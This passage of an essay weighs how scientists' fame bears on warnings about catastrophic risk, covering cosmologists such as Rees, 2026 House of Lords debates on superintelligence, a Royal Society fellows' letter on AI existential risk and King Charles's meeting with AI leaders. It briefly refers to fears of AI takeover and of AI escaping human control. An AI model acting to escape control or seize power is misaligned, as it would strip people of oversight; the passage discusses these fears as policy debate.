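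A scientist's fame is more useful for helping people decide what to look into than for settling what to believe. Price feared that serious researchers would avoid the subject out of embarrassment, and someone of Rees's rank can reduce that embarrassment without being right about any particular virus. The Astronomer Royal's worry is a sensible reason to spend an afternoon reading about engineered pandemics, but not to adopt his estimate of their probability.

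### What astronomy can contribute

Holz told Physics Today in 2026 that physicists have "a moral responsibility to engage" with catastrophic risks that come from scientific progress. He added that cosmologists are predisposed to see the big picture because they are used to the size and age of the universe. The magazine noted that Rees, Holz and Tegmark all have backgrounds in cosmology.

The argument from responsibility is strongest for nuclear weapons, which physicists invented. It gives physicists a reason to speak up, but it doesn't make their claims more likely to be true. It applies less clearly to viruses.

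A cosmologist's perspective helps with one half of the expected-loss calculation, the size of the loss. Someone who thinks daily about the next billion years will find it easier to grasp how much would be lost if humanity went extinct. But knowing the age of the universe doesn't help anyone estimate the other half, the probability of a catastrophe from, for example, an engineered virus. Three cosmologists are also a small sample, since thousands of others have the same view of deep time and have never founded anything.

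The kind of reasoning astronomers practise is a stronger argument. They can't run experiments on galaxies, so they have to draw conclusions from what has already happened, while allowing for the fact that observers exist only where conditions permit. The 1983 paper on the vacuum required that skill, as did the debate about survivorship that followed. Astronomers are also the obvious people to ask about asteroids and solar storms, but some of the risks to which Rees's training is most relevant are among those that worry him least. He ranks asteroids low, for example, because the danger isn't growing.

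### Who vouches for AI warnings now

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence within three weeks. Lord Fairfax opened the first by asking the government to recognise an extinction threat, to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to seek an international agreement against it. On 29 January Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked for an international moratorium.

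Rees did not speak in either of the two debates, and nobody mentioned him. Peers other than ministers made 22 speeches, of which eight cited executives of Anthropic and five cited Hinton, according to Hansard (2026). Several peers thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support or its briefings. Fairfax traced his lifelong interest to *The Silicon Idol*, a book by someone other than Rees, whom he called "a brilliant Oxford astrophysicist".

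Some of the arguments resemble his. In the first debate, as Hansard records, Baroness Harding recommended a body like the Warnock committee on embryo research, one of Rees's favourite examples of successful regulation. But she could easily have thought of it without Rees, because the Warnock committee is famous in British politics and a Lords committee on AI had recommended the same approach eight years earlier.

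Hinton and the executives know far more about AI than Rees does, but citing them did not settle the debate. Lord Tarassenko pointed out that experts disagree about how near superintelligence is, with Hinton at one end and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, at the other. Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one was highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. The minister did not commit to a moratorium and defended the policy of regulating most AI where people use it.

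The executives also have an obvious conflict of interest, and critics often dismiss their warnings as advertising. That objection prompted a letter from mathematicians. On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, to express "extreme concern" about what AI might mean for humanity and civilisation. In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, they stated that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. The mathematician Ben Green explained the reason for the letter on Terence Tao's blog. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) argued that mathematicians could see the speed of progress for themselves, without relying on the companies.

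Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, supported the letter but could not be an original signatory because he had worked with the industry. His case shows how hard it is to find a witness who is both well informed and independent. In the trust experiment described above, critics lost more influence from working in an unrelated field than from having a conflict of interest, so independence alone may not persuade many people.

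The mathematicians had first-hand evidence for part of their case. They wrote in their letter that in three months the leading models had gone from about the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions. That is a good reason to think AI is improving very fast. Whether fast improvement leads to extinction is a separate question, and mathematicians have no more training in it than cosmologists do.

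The letter asked the Royal Society to declare an emergency, and almost 200 researchers signed it within a day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). Another 500 mathematicians eventually endorsed it. The Society held a conference on 29 October, which about 300 people attended in person and 700 online. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubted that this was the response the signatories had in mind.

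*The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (Number 10, 2026) quotes the Society's summary of the meeting, which begins with new possibilities for mathematics and questions about how people carry out, understand and share research. These concerns are closer to those of a separate declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners than to the survival of civilisation. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) describes that declaration as a protest about the tech industry's effect on their discipline. Rees once held Nurse's job, but the reports of the letter and the conference do not describe him as involved in either.

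The day after the mathematicians wrote, King Charles hosted AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sarah Friar of OpenAI attended, along with Britain's AI minister. *King Charles III holds court with AI’s biggest players* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the king asked them whether "we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late". He spoke of "existential dangers" if the technology fell into the wrong hands, which is closer to Rees's fear of misuse than to Hinton's fear of takeover. Gioino doesn't connect Rees with the meeting, and Rees had given up the title of Astronomer Royal the year before.

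The king has no expertise in AI, so his part in the meeting rested almost entirely on his standing. That was enough to bring rival companies to a country house in Ayrshire and put their discussion in the news, but not to make them agree. Huang replied that safety was the responsibility of each company, and Trump had already dismissed the idea of slowing down.
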